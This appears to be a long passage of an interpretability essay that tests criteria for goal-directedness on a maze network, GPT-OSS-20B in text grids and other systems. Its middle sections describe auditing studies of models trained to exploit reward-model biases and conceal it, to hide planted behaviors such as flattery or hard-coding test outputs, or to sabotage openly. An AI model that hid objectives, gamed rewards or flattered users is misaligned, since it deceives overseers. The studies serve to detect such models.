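Colognese and Jose's comparison of cheese with a red gem also has a weakness, because the gem was harder for probes to find in the raw picture. The mouse was harder still, though, and the later layers tracked it easily. The method failed completely on the corner. Every network tracked the top-right location, so the probes could not detect the corner-seeking network's goal, even though a person can guess it by watching the network in a few mazes.

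### Later work on these networks

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) traces the computation in Mini and colleagues' network to its last convolutional layer, where several channels act like commands. When the activations in channel 121 have a high total, the mouse goes up, and channel 73 does the same for going right. When the cheese was in the training region, a total above 30 in channel 121 meant the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was above 30, the mouse at a decision square still went up about 95 percent of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese.

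In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent. The edit removed a push upward, which seldom helps in these mazes, so the increase does not show that the edit strengthened a goal of getting cheese. The post's hypothesis is that many such components each push for some action, some toward the cheese and some toward the corner, and that the mouse follows the stronger total. Its guess about the origin of this split is that the network first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and finished training before it had lost the older habit.

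In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested whether the network treated the corner only as a stop on the way to the cheese. They put the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese elsewhere. If the corner were a subgoal, the mouse should have set off for the cheese, but the network gave less than 10 percent probability to the move toward it. In a different maze, which had no cheese, the path to the corner began with a step left. The network chose left over up with 96 percent probability, so it had learned more than a habit of going up. Each result comes from a single maze, so both are suggestive at best.

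### A new goal or a new belief about the cheese

When an edit to channel 55 sends the mouse to an empty square, the network may have acquired a new target, or it may still be seeking cheese but have a wrong belief about where the cheese is. A reader of the forum post immediately asked why the team called the channel part of the network's "cheese-seeking motivation" when it might just encode a belief about the cheese's location.

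The reply was that motivation has to reduce to simple operations somewhere. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation moves the mouse toward a location that tracks the cheese, so changing the network's representation of the cheese's location is one way to redirect the motivation. The reader agreed with this reduction but doubted that editing beliefs would dependably control a smarter system with complicated plans. For example, it is hard to see which false belief would reliably make a robot put red balls in a blue basket.

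The evidence favors the reader's description. Activity in channel 55 follows the cheese around the picture, as a belief should. The network also treats an edited location the way it treats real cheese. When researchers patched in cheese from a place near the corner, the mouse went there, but it usually ignored places far from the corner. A command to go somewhere, or a new final target, should still work in places where the network tends to pass up cheese. Something else in the network determines how strongly the mouse pursues a given piece of cheese, and the edit does not change it.

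The word "belief" applies only in a limited sense here. The network's only known use for the cheese's location is to approach it, and it has no memory, so it can't find out that it was wrong by reaching the empty square. The researchers also hold the edit in place at every step. Under these conditions, the interpretations "the cheese is here" and "go here if it isn't too far" predict the same path.

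The two-by-two test of goal and belief would need an internal state that determines whether the mouse pursues the cheese or the corner, and nobody has isolated one. An easier experiment would combine two existing tools by subtracting the cheese vector and then training a probe on a later layer to locate the cheese. If the probe can't locate it, the subtraction removes information about where the cheese is. If the probe still locates the cheese but the mouse walks past it, the subtraction changes how the network uses that information, which would be much closer to changing a goal.

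*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* describes a network with five convolutional layers that learned to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. Some channels in the first layer each detected one kind of target, but in later layers the same channels were active for all four at different strengths. In a maze without locks, the network went for the blue key 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94 percent of the time. Activations in that layer normally rise each time the agent collects something, so it is again unclear whether the edit changed the network's goal or made it believe it already had the blue key.

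### How the network does on each criterion

The eleven channels partly meet the first criterion, a localized representation that controls many behaviors. On the locality scale from 0 to 1, they score 0.51 when counted by channels (11 of 128) and 0.24 when counted by activations (2,816 of 32,768). A single activation can redirect the mouse, but each place in the maze requires a different one, so no single activation represents the target. The network is too simple to test for breadth because it can only walk, and turning toward the cheese at a hundred different forks is still one behavior.

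On invariance, the code for the cheese does well and the target does badly. The channels track cheese in mazes of every size and layout, but whether the mouse pursues it changes from maze to maze. The target would be invariant if the network had a conditional goal, such as "get the cheese if it is near enough to the corner, and otherwise go to the corner". Mini and colleagues found some support for this when they fitted the same three distances to 13 of Langosco's networks. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to go for cheese that was farther from the corner. But the rule still mispredicts more than one maze in six, and nobody has found a signal inside the network that computes these distances, so for now the condition is a summary of the results rather than a goal.

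The evidence is weakest for the third criterion, sensitivity to the goal's content. The 40 percent figure counts any change in the likeliest action, whether or not the new action led toward the patched location, so it is not a swap rate. It also includes mazes where the same turn is right for both locations and no change should occur. Rerunning the analysis only on mazes where the two locations lie in different directions would give a proper score, though only for where the network goes. Nobody in this line of work replaced "cheese" with another kind of target, and it is still unclear whether the content is cheese or something like "yellow patch". Colognese and Jose give a small hint in a footnote, reporting that their method of telling the target from a decoy still worked to some extent when the decoy was a yellow star.

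On the criterion of use in selecting actions, the channels clearly take part, but they supply information rather than the standard for choosing among actions. Whatever makes cheese attractive is probably in the weights, as it was in the Sokoban network, where paths started from target squares. The network must settle whether the mouse heads for the cheese or the corner somewhere between the middle layer, where channel 55 marks the cheese, and the last convolutional layer, where channel 121 pushes the mouse up. To find the standard, researchers would have to trace the computation between those layers and see what makes a distant piece of cheese count for less.

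## Language models tested against the four criteria

The maze network can pursue only goals it learned in training, but a language model also takes on goals from its instructions. The same model will try to cross a grid, plan a holiday or write a sonnet, depending on what someone asks for. Researchers have looked for both goals stated in a prompt and goals fixed in the weights by training, which require different tests.

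### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids drawn as text. Each square was a symbol, such as # for a wall, G for the goal and A for the agent. They prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model reasoned briefly in writing, gave one move and received the updated grid. The team ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes.

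The model chose a best move 97.3 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 percent on the largest. It made no mistakes in open grids, but was right only 66.6 percent of the time in mazes without loops. A system with a steady goal and limited ability would perform this way, but a bundle of heuristics would probably do worse on hard grids too.

To see whether the layout mattered, the team mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, which rules out crude biases such as the maze network's tendency to head toward the top-right corner. But the wording, symbols and task stayed the same, so the test covers only a small part of what "invariance across contexts" requires.

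When the team also hid parts of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked toward known dead ends, and so did the stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking. Poor ability and a weak goal would look the same under these conditions, so the researchers used only fully visible grids.

### The useless key

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 percent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs, compared with 75.5 percent in the same grids without a key.

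The pull seems real but modest. In an open grid, a random step brings the agent closer to a given square at most about half the time, so 75 percent is more than chance would explain. But the model chose a best move 97.2 percent of the time in the grids without a door, so the 75 percent figure is based on few moves.

Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict between the goal in the prompt and something the model learned in training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. The prompt may also be responsible, because it explains at length how keys work and stresses that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. Four versions of the prompt could separate these two causes by calling the object either "key" or a meaningless name, and either including or omitting the explanation. The pull toward the key should depend mostly on the name if it comes from training, and mostly on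 the explanation if it comes from the prompt.

### Reading the model's map

The researchers then trained probes to find out what the model represents about the grid. Each probe received the activations at the end of the prompt, together with the row and column of one square, and predicted what was on that square. Repeating this for every square produces a map. A probe with a hidden layer got about 70 percent of squares right overall, and 75.7 percent on grids 11 squares wide, where a linear probe got 39.1 percent. The probe with the hidden layer tended to mark several neighboring squares as the goal. Its top prediction for the goal's location was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids, but it placed walls less reliably.

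The team took the gap between the probes as a sign that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. That does not follow, because a linear probe of this design could hardly have succeeded. Its score for label c on the square at (x, y) has the form

s_c = w_c·h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c

where h is the vector of activations and the other letters are numbers that the probe learns. Within one run h is fixed, so w_c·h is a constant, and each label wins in a single patch with straight edges. Such a probe cannot draw scattered walls, however simply the model stores them. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

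The decoded maps also helped distinguish a weak goal from poor information. If the model acts on a blurred map, moves that look like mistakes in the real grid may be sensible on the map. On average, 57.9 percent of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map, with 88.4 percent in fairly open grids and 37.4 percent in the mazes without loops. The researchers conclude that many errors come from inaccurate information rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

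The reasoning is sound, but the 57.9 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open grid, moving up is optimal for roughly half of all possible goal positions, so many wrong moves would count as optimal even on an unrelated map. Scoring the same moves on maps decoded from other grids would show how many.

If the model acts on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid. But averaged over grid sizes, 82.5 percent of moves were optimal on the decoded map and 86.9 percent on the real grid. The team attributes this to information lost when a blurred location is reduced to one square, and the fit did improve when they considered several candidate squares. However, extra candidates may also give any move more chances to count as optimal.

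### Maps and plans after reasoning

The probe read the map less accurately after the model had reasoned about its move. Its accuracy fell from 75 to 60 percent, and it found both the agent and the goal less often. But the next move became easier to read. A decoder that predicted ten moves at once got the first one right 41.5 percent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. It predicted sequences of five or more moves better with activations from before the reasoning, getting the first five all correct 7.3 percent of the time.

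The researchers compare this with random guessing, which would get five moves right 0.1 percent of the time. But paths through a grid often continue in a straight line. Suppose each move repeats the previous one 60 percent of the time. A decoder that read only the first move and predicted the same direction throughout would get all five right about 0.415 × 0.6⁴ = 5.4 percent of the time. The evidence that the next move is readable is therefore good, but the evidence for a plan several moves long is weaker than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

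The timing of a probe matters as much as its accuracy for monitoring a model's goal. The model's goal was the same square before and after it reasoned, but a probe applied after the reasoning would detect less information about that square.

### What patching changed

To test what the activations control, rather than what can be read from them, the team made pairs of small grids that differed in where the goal or the agent was. The goal-swap test requires pairs in which no move is best in both grids and the model moves correctly in each, so they kept only those. They then patched activations from one run into the other at the symbols of the whole grid, only the symbols that differed, the end of the prompt, or the end of the reasoning.

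| Patch | Result |
|---|---|
| One layer (early, middle or late) | The move changed in 0 of 456 runs |
| All layers at once | The move changed, but only for patches at the grid symbols or just before the answer |
| Control: both grids call for the same move | The move stayed the same in 144 of 144 runs |

The control shows that the patches did not simply disrupt the model, but the successful patches reveal little about a goal. Information about the grid reaches the rest of the model only through the activations at the grid symbols, so replacing those activations in every layer is much like showing the model the other grid. Just before it answers, the model has usually already chosen a move in its written reasoning, so a patch then may transfer only that move.

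The failures are also hard to interpret. A patch may fail because the model copied the goal's location to other parts of the text before the patched layer, or because it reads the grid again in later layers. The model could also repeat a move already named in its written reasoning. Patching blocks of neighboring layers would show how widely the information is spread.

The maze network was far easier to control, since changing one activation could send the mouse to a different place. Other language models may behave more like GPT-OSS-20B than like the maze network. Arghal and colleagues cite a similar gap found by Choi and colleagues, who could read attributes from individual layers with probes but had to edit much more of the network to have an effect.

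### A model with a planted objective

Nobody can check a verdict about GPT-OSS-20B's goal against a known answer. Marks and colleagues created a case with such an answer for their 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude Haiku to give whatever answers reward models rate highly, and to hide that it was doing so. (A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters.)

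Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a public version of the auditing game model from Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend films. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited all but five of these biases. Finally, they trained it not to disclose any of this when questioned.

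Researchers know what they trained such a model to do, but it may have learned something else, like the network that learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. The replication team therefore tested the five omitted biases and found that the model had come to exploit these more as well, which suggests a shared objective rather than separate habits. Another version, which only imitated high-scoring answers, exploited the practiced biases more and the omitted ones less. That looks more like habit, although the team suspects that imperfect filtering of the training data taught this version to avoid the omitted biases.

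But the documents had also described the omitted biases, so the model might simply have adopted every habit they mention. A stricter test introduces a new bias in the prompt. The model reads several news articles, one of which reports that reward models favor a feature such as bullet points, and then answers a question about another article. In the control version, the article attributes the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model whose goal is to score well with reward models should use more bullet points when the preference is attributed to them.

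This test follows the same logic as the reward-seeking experiments of Højmark and colleagues, but it puts an article in the prompt instead of training the model further. The difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training in the Haiku model. It grew only a little in the Llama model, and the margins of error largely overlapped. This result only weakly supports the replication's conclusion that the Llama model has internalized its objective. Whether the model has the goal it was trained to have is therefore less certain than the training procedure suggests.

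### Finding the objective

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who did not know what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the hidden objective. Some of the clues came from unusual prompts. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 percent of samples revealed something about the biases. Having it write about the assistant in the third person raised this to 11.4 percent. Neither method worked on the Llama model once it had learned to conceal its objective.

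AI agents have since replayed the game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and many agents that pooled their findings found it 42 percent of the time. Tools for looking inside the model and a search engine for its training data helped most.

Auditors' access to the training data makes these successes less informative about goals inside networks. According to Anthropic, the earlier internal tools helped auditors trace odd behavior to the documents that caused it. An auditor who reads a document about chocolate and reward models doesn't have to recognize the objective in the activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a version of the game in which auditors did not have the training data. They found the objective less than 3 percent of the time with other tools, and 12 to 15 percent with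 a new method that describes activations in English.

A team only had to name the objective to win any of these games, so it could win without changing anything inside the model. In the Llama model, the best candidate for an internal state is one sparse autoencoder feature. It is active when the model adds a country's population in parentheses, writes needless decimals, recommends a film or urges the user to vote. It is also active on the documents about the biases. In the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, including machine learning.

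That is a promising lead for the first criterion, but the replication reports no experiment that altered the feature. The team already has questions for such an experiment, covering five practiced and five omitted biases. It could measure the feature's breadth by suppressing it, counting how many of the ten behaviors weaken, and comparing that count with the result of suppressing random features of similar activity. With the feature suppressed, the model should still be able to write a good recipe, but without adding chocolate.

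*43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* compares answers that conceal the planted objective with answers that admit it. Some of the differences arose in training, and others were already present in the original model. A model could use features related to hiding an objective to keep any secret, so an auditor who found them would not learn what the secret is.

### Fifty-six hidden behaviors

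*AuditBench* trained 56 models because one planted objective is too few to compare methods. It planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, each in two ways, using either fictional documents about the behavior or example conversations that show it. It then used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing. One rewards concealment, and the stricter one also penalizes confession. An AI agent questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

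With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool had a second model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or changed activations helped less, and their value depended on how the behavior got there:

| How the model learned the behavior | Simpler concealment training | Stricter concealment training |
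|---|---|---|
| Documents | Up 6.7 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Almost no change | Down 3.8 points |

These are averages over five tools, and some of the poor results are due to the particular tool. Steering models toward honesty cut the agent's overall success to 22.3 percent, partly because steered models falsely reported faults. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better honesty vector, applied more gently, raised the share of behaviors found in the models trained on documents to between 83 and 91 percent, from 42 to 44 percent without steering. This is a large gain for auditing, but honesty steering changes what a model discloses, so its success does not show where the behavior comes from.

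Being able to read activations also did not ensure that the agent drew the right conclusion from them. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoders showed the agent features for the format of competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

Most of the 14 behaviors are better described as traits than as goals. One model flatters every user, and another grows more excitable as a conversation goes on. The behavior closest to a goal is steering conversations to make the user emotionally attached to the model. Even in that case, the agent only has to describe the behavior. Telling whether it is a goal or a trait would require checking whether the model changes its approach when warmth drives a particular user away.

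Models that hide nothing are easier to audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and did not flag two harmless ones.

### Editing a description of the activations

Anthropic's method for describing activations comes closer to a causal test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. One copy of a model turns an activation vector into a few phrases of English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from those phrases. The two copies are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Because the second copy accepts any text, researchers can edit the description, convert the original and edited versions into vectors, and use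 the difference to steer the model.

In one experiment, the description of a model's activations included the idea that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, which changed its outputs. They took this as evidence that the description had captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker interpretation. Steering this way feeds the edited claim into the model, which may react as if its instructions had been changed to penalize even numbers. The state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning toward certain outputs, and in each case the outputs would shift in the same direction.

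Their objection seems right, and one can take it further. If the state is a belief about what earns a reward, then the edit changed the model's information but not whatever makes it seek rewards, just as moving the imaginary cheese didn't change the mouse's interest in cheese. Researchers would also have to edit "wants a high score" into "wants a low score", both alone and together with the edit about even numbers, to complete the two-by-two test of goal and belief.

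Šekrst and Geld also question the method's measure of success. They argue that a good reconstruction shows that the description identifies the activation, not that the description is accurate, much as a license plate identifies a car without showing how its engine works. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that every ability they measured improved early in training, but that long training could make the method worse at some auditing tasks.

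Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools of this kind help predict what a model would do in a changed situation, the skill the third criterion calls for. An AI agent read a transcript of odd behavior and judged whether a specific change to the prompt would alter it. Agents that also had one of three tools for reading activations did no better than agents with only the transcript. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behavior and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never said that one caused the other. The behaviors were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may do better on elaborate deception. For now, Karvonen and colleagues treat causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

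### Goals in the prompt and goals in the weights

When a goal comes from the prompt, the activations must carry it from the instruction to the choice of a move. Researchers can therefore look for the state that carries it, and obtain a replacement by running the model with a different instruction. For example, they could draw grids with squares G and K in different directions, tell the model to reach one or the other, and patch activations between the runs. Researchers would learn little more from patching the words of the instruction in every layer than from rewriting the prompt. It would be more informative to patch a few layers at later words, where the model has already combined the instruction with the grid.

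A goal fixed in the weights may not appear as an activation, just as the thermostat's 20 degrees never did. A model that always seeks high scores may have no activation that switches on when it seeks them, and patching between two of its runs cannot reveal what both runs share. Researchers can instead compare the model with an earlier version of itself. This is easy for the models with planted behaviors because their training put all the changes into adapters, which are sets of added weights. Removing the adapters restores the original Llama model.

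This places the planted objective in a known set of weights, but those weights also hold facts about 52 biases, a habit of concealment and whatever else the training taught. The set is much larger than the smallest set of parameters that would have to change for the model to pursue a different objective.

The two kinds of goal usually work together. GPT-OSS-20B heads for G because its prompt contains an instruction to do so and training made it follow prompts. In the bullet-point test, the goal of pleasing reward models comes from the weights, and the information about what those models favor comes from the prompt. Finding the goal in a prompt seldom requires an internal test, since anyone with access to the prompt can read it. An internal test is more useful for learning whether the weights contain something that competes with that goal, as they may in the case of the key.

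### Verdicts

| Criterion | GPT-OSS-20B, told to reach G | Llama model with the planted objective |
|---|---|---|
| Localized state that controls many behaviors | Not found | Candidate feature, no causal test |
| Invariance | Good across layouts, otherwise untested | Good for omitted biases, weak for new ones |
| Sensitivity to the goal's content | Untested, since edits only moved the goal or the agent | Weak evidence from behavior, none from edits |
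| Use in selecting actions | Uses the grid, but nobody has isolated a standard | Untested |

Patching did not find a goal in the model tested on grids, but the model may still have one. The patches covered three layers, one at a time, on grids of one size, and a model can use a goal that is spread over many layers. If patching blocks of layers also fails, the better conclusion would be that the model has no compact goal state, even though it clearly goes where the prompt sends it. For the model with the planted objective, training gives good reason to expect an objective and a feature activates in the right places, but the only evidence of what the objective is comes from the model's answers.

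## Where the criteria conflict and how they might be combined

GPT-OSS-20B headed for its goal equally well when researchers rotated the grid, but they found no compact state that represented the goal. Their patching may have been too weak to detect one. The criteria can also conflict directly, because a feature that helps a system meet one criterion can make it fail another.

### Redundant copies

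Suppose the parcel robot keeps three copies of its destination, each in 10 of its 1,000 units, and follows the majority. If each copy independently has a 10 percent chance of going wrong, two or more will go wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. This makes the robot more dependable than one with a single copy, which would go to the wrong place 10 percent of the time. But a researcher who edits one copy at a time will see no effect and may conclude that the robot has no localized goal.

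Redundancy mainly makes the goal harder to find. The goal is still fairly compact, since changing any two copies redirects the robot, and needing 20 units instead of 10 lowers the locality score only from 0.67 to 0.57.

When GPT-2 Small continues "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads do most to promote "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's preference for the correct name is normally 2.57 logits (the raw scores a model turns into probabilities), and that removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

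Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the network is intact. Their method therefore measures how much more each head matters once the main heads are removed. It ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything switches on when researchers remove a component. They studied how four larger models judge statements true or false, and found components that constantly push against the main signal in proportion to its strength:

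E = b + γλ

Here E is the component's contribution to the correct verdict, b is its baseline, and λ is the strength of the main signal, which is normally 1 and falls to 0 when researchers neutralize it. For a counterweight, γ is negative. With made-up values of b = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in normal operation and +1 when the signal is neutralized. It follows the same rule in both cases, although the change can look like a response to the loss of the signal. Of 81 components that the main signal could reach, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that researchers could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

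A network that still pursues its goal after an ablation doesn't necessarily contain a second copy of the goal. The difference matters for changing the goal. A second copy would keep steering the network toward the old target until someone edited it too, while a component that had partly counteracted the old target would partly counteract the new one in much the same way. It is also unclear whether the maze network contains a second copy, since real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than edits to all eleven cheese-tracking channels did.

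### A slot that every prompt rewrites

A language model can have a state that is very sensitive to content but hardly invariant. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, gave Gemma models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. They copied the activations at the colon just before the answer into a prompt that had no examples, and the model performed the task. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, the copied activations worked better when the original prompt had more examples. For the other two, which involved counting colors or fruit in a list, copying never recovered even half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave.

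Replacing one task's activations with another's makes the model do the other task, so the state they encode clearly affects what the model does. But the next prompt overwrites that state, and even within one prompt it appears only at certain points, mainly at that colon. Simple probes could identify the task almost everywhere in the prompt, but transplanting activations from most of those places did not make the model switch tasks. A researcher relying on probes would think the state lasted much longer than it does.

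These tasks are routines rather than targets, but a destination named in a prompt could behave the same way. Much of the conflict disappears once researchers specify how long the goal should last. A taxi driver's destination changes with every passenger, but it should stay the same through a detour or a phone call during the ride. To test a goal set by a prompt, researchers should therefore vary everything except the instruction. If the driver also wants to earn a certain amount by midnight, researchers would have to compare several rides to detect that goal.

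### A drive without a slot

Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness, where a system's goal is separate from the abilities it uses to pursue it, from messy goal-directedness, where heuristics, impulses and desires are tangled together. One of his examples is a bond trader whose rules of thumb work better than reasoning through every trade, but would work badly in cryptocurrency markets.

Suppose a network trades bonds by 40 such rules, each of which tends to increase profit. The drive for profit affects every trade and stays the same from day to day, so it meets the invariance criterion well as long as the network trades bonds. But no state in the network represents profit, so researchers can't replace a single state to make the network keep the savings safe instead. They would have to rewrite the rules one by one.

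Abel and Ho suggest another way to detect the difference, based on how goals combine. Someone who wants to run a marathon without getting injured still trains, but increases the distance gradually. Combining behaviors directly can go wrong. In their example, a rat could have one goal of reaching a big cheese and a small blue one, and another of reaching the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes might take it straight to the big cheese and past both small ones, while a rat that combined the goals would plan a route to all three. Researchers could try this on a network that pursues different goals at different times, by activating two of them together and checking whether the network plans for both or only averages the two behaviors.

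### A direction without a target

Trait directions can be more stable than goals. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted directions for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior at 17 points during training of the language model OLMo-3-7B. Directions extracted after 0.22 percent of pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, so the steering effect was more stable than the directions themselves.

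This invariance is impressive, but it isn't evidence of a target. "Humorous" describes how a text reads, regardless of its effects. "Evil" is less clear, because the researchers define it as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people, which sounds like a goal. But they scored each answer on how strongly it expressed the trait, not on whether following it would harm anyone.

A trait can also be less steady than the direction that represents it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links chat models' default helpful character to one direction, and reports that a model can drift away from the helpful end of that direction during certain ordinary conversations. If the model pursues a goal only as part of that character, it may stop pursuing the goal when it drifts.

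### Easy to read, hard to control

People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have locked in by selling. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they found a direction that separated open outcomes from settled ones, including on new prompts. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

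A push of −50 along this direction raised the average bet by about 12 francs, and a push of +50 raised it by about 7 francs. The median change was zero both times. If the model's bets depended on this direction, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. The language models that Walsh and Barkett tested without steering had not reproduced the human pattern either, so the direction may have had little to do with betting.

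*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) provides a stronger example, because steering along another direction did work. It studied conflicting instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Steering along the direction that best separated the cases reached only 0.156 on the measure of success, while steering along the average of four other probes' directions reached 0.530.

How accurately a probe reads a property from a layer sometimes indicates how well steering works there. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares layers of speech-recognition models. In HuBERT, layers where probes read the speaker's age more accurately also tended to be better places to steer (correlation 0.64), but in Whisper there was no such relationship for the speaker's sex (0.004). *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a direction that was readable and useful for control but not essential. Adding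 the direction changed the language a model wrote in, but removing it did not completely erase the model's information about which language to use.

None of the four criteria requires that a probe be able to read the goal from the network. A successful probe, like the one that read GPT-OSS-20B's map of the grid, can therefore only suggest where to intervene.

### Six systems compared

A lookup table can play a game perfectly without having anything the criteria look for. In tic-tac-toe, a table with one good move for each of the 4,520 positions in which the game isn't over would never lose. (A table for chess would need more than 10⁴⁰ entries, so nobody could build one.) Forum writer dxu suggests that a goal representation is roughly what you get when specifying an outcome is simpler than constraining all the paths that lead to it. Eight lines of three squares are enough to specify a win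 in tic-tac-toe, but the table lists moves instead of using those lines.

Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. A program that searches through possible games needs one change, from preferring three in a row to avoiding it, while the table's author would have to reconsider almost every entry. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* draws a similar distinction between people who tend to tell the truth and people who value telling it. Similarly, the table tends to win, but the preference for winning may have existed only in whoever computed its entries.

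| System | Localized control | Invariance | Sensitivity to content | Use in selecting actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 degrees | Partly: the target is compact but controls only heating and cooling | Yes: the target is the same in any weather | Yes: set to 18, it keeps the room at 18 | Yes: it compares the temperature with the target |
| Chess engine | Yes: one evaluation function shapes attack, defense and endgames | Yes: the same function scores every position | Yes: with the function reversed, it plays to lose | Yes: it picks the move that scores best |
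| Perfect lookup table | No: each position has its own entry | No: it plays well everywhere, but has no goal state that could stay the same | No: a new goal requires new entries throughout | No: it retrieves a move without comparing any |
| Maze network | Partly: eleven channels redirect the mouse, but it can only walk | Partly: they track the cheese in every maze, but the mouse doesn't always pursue it | Partly: edits change the location, and nobody has replaced the cheese | Partly: the channels supply information, and the standard is unknown |
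| Prompted language-model agent | Unknown: patching single layers had no effect | Partly: it copes with new layouts, but a new prompt replaces the goal | Unknown: a new prompt changes the target, but nobody has swapped it internally | Unknown: nobody has isolated a standard |
| Network with a trait direction | Partly: it affects many behaviors but represents no target | Yes: the direction works across topics | No: there is no outcome to replace | Partly: it favors some answers, whatever they lead to |

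The thermostat is a much simpler machine than the maze network, but it does better on the criteria because they concern whether a system has a goal, not how skillfully it pursues one. Better experiments could change the prompted agent's row a great deal, but not the lookup table's.

### Four ways to combine the criteria

If a system must fully meet all four criteria to have a goal, only the chess engine has one. If the last two are enough, sensitivity to content and use in selecting actions, the thermostat has one too.

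Counting the criteria each system meets gives stranger results. With one point for each "yes" and half a point for each "partly", the maze network and the network with a trait direction both score 2, even though the maze network steers a mouse to a place and the trait direction has no target. The prompted agent scores anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5, depending on how its unknown entries turn out.

Counting makes more sense when the tests are unreliable. Suppose each test passes 80 percent of systems that have a goal and 20 percent of those that don't, with independent errors. The table shows how many systems would qualify.

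| Tests a system must pass | Systems with a goal | Systems without one |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 41% | 0.2% |
| At least three | 82% | 3% |
| At least two | 97% | 18% |
| At least one | 99.8% | 59% |

Requiring all four criteria would miss most of the goals. But real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a researcher examines the wrong part of a network, that mistake could cause all four criteria to fail, so the middle rows are probably too optimistic.

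The remaining option is to treat having a goal as a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein do this for beliefs, holding that the better a representation meets their standards, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Someone still has to decide how to combine the scores, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented networks:

| Network | Localized control | Invariance | Content | Use | Average | Minimum |
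|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

Network A has more of a goal than network B if the scores on the four criteria are averaged, but less if only the lowest score counts. A weighted average also ranks B higher if content gets more than 40 percent of the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally.

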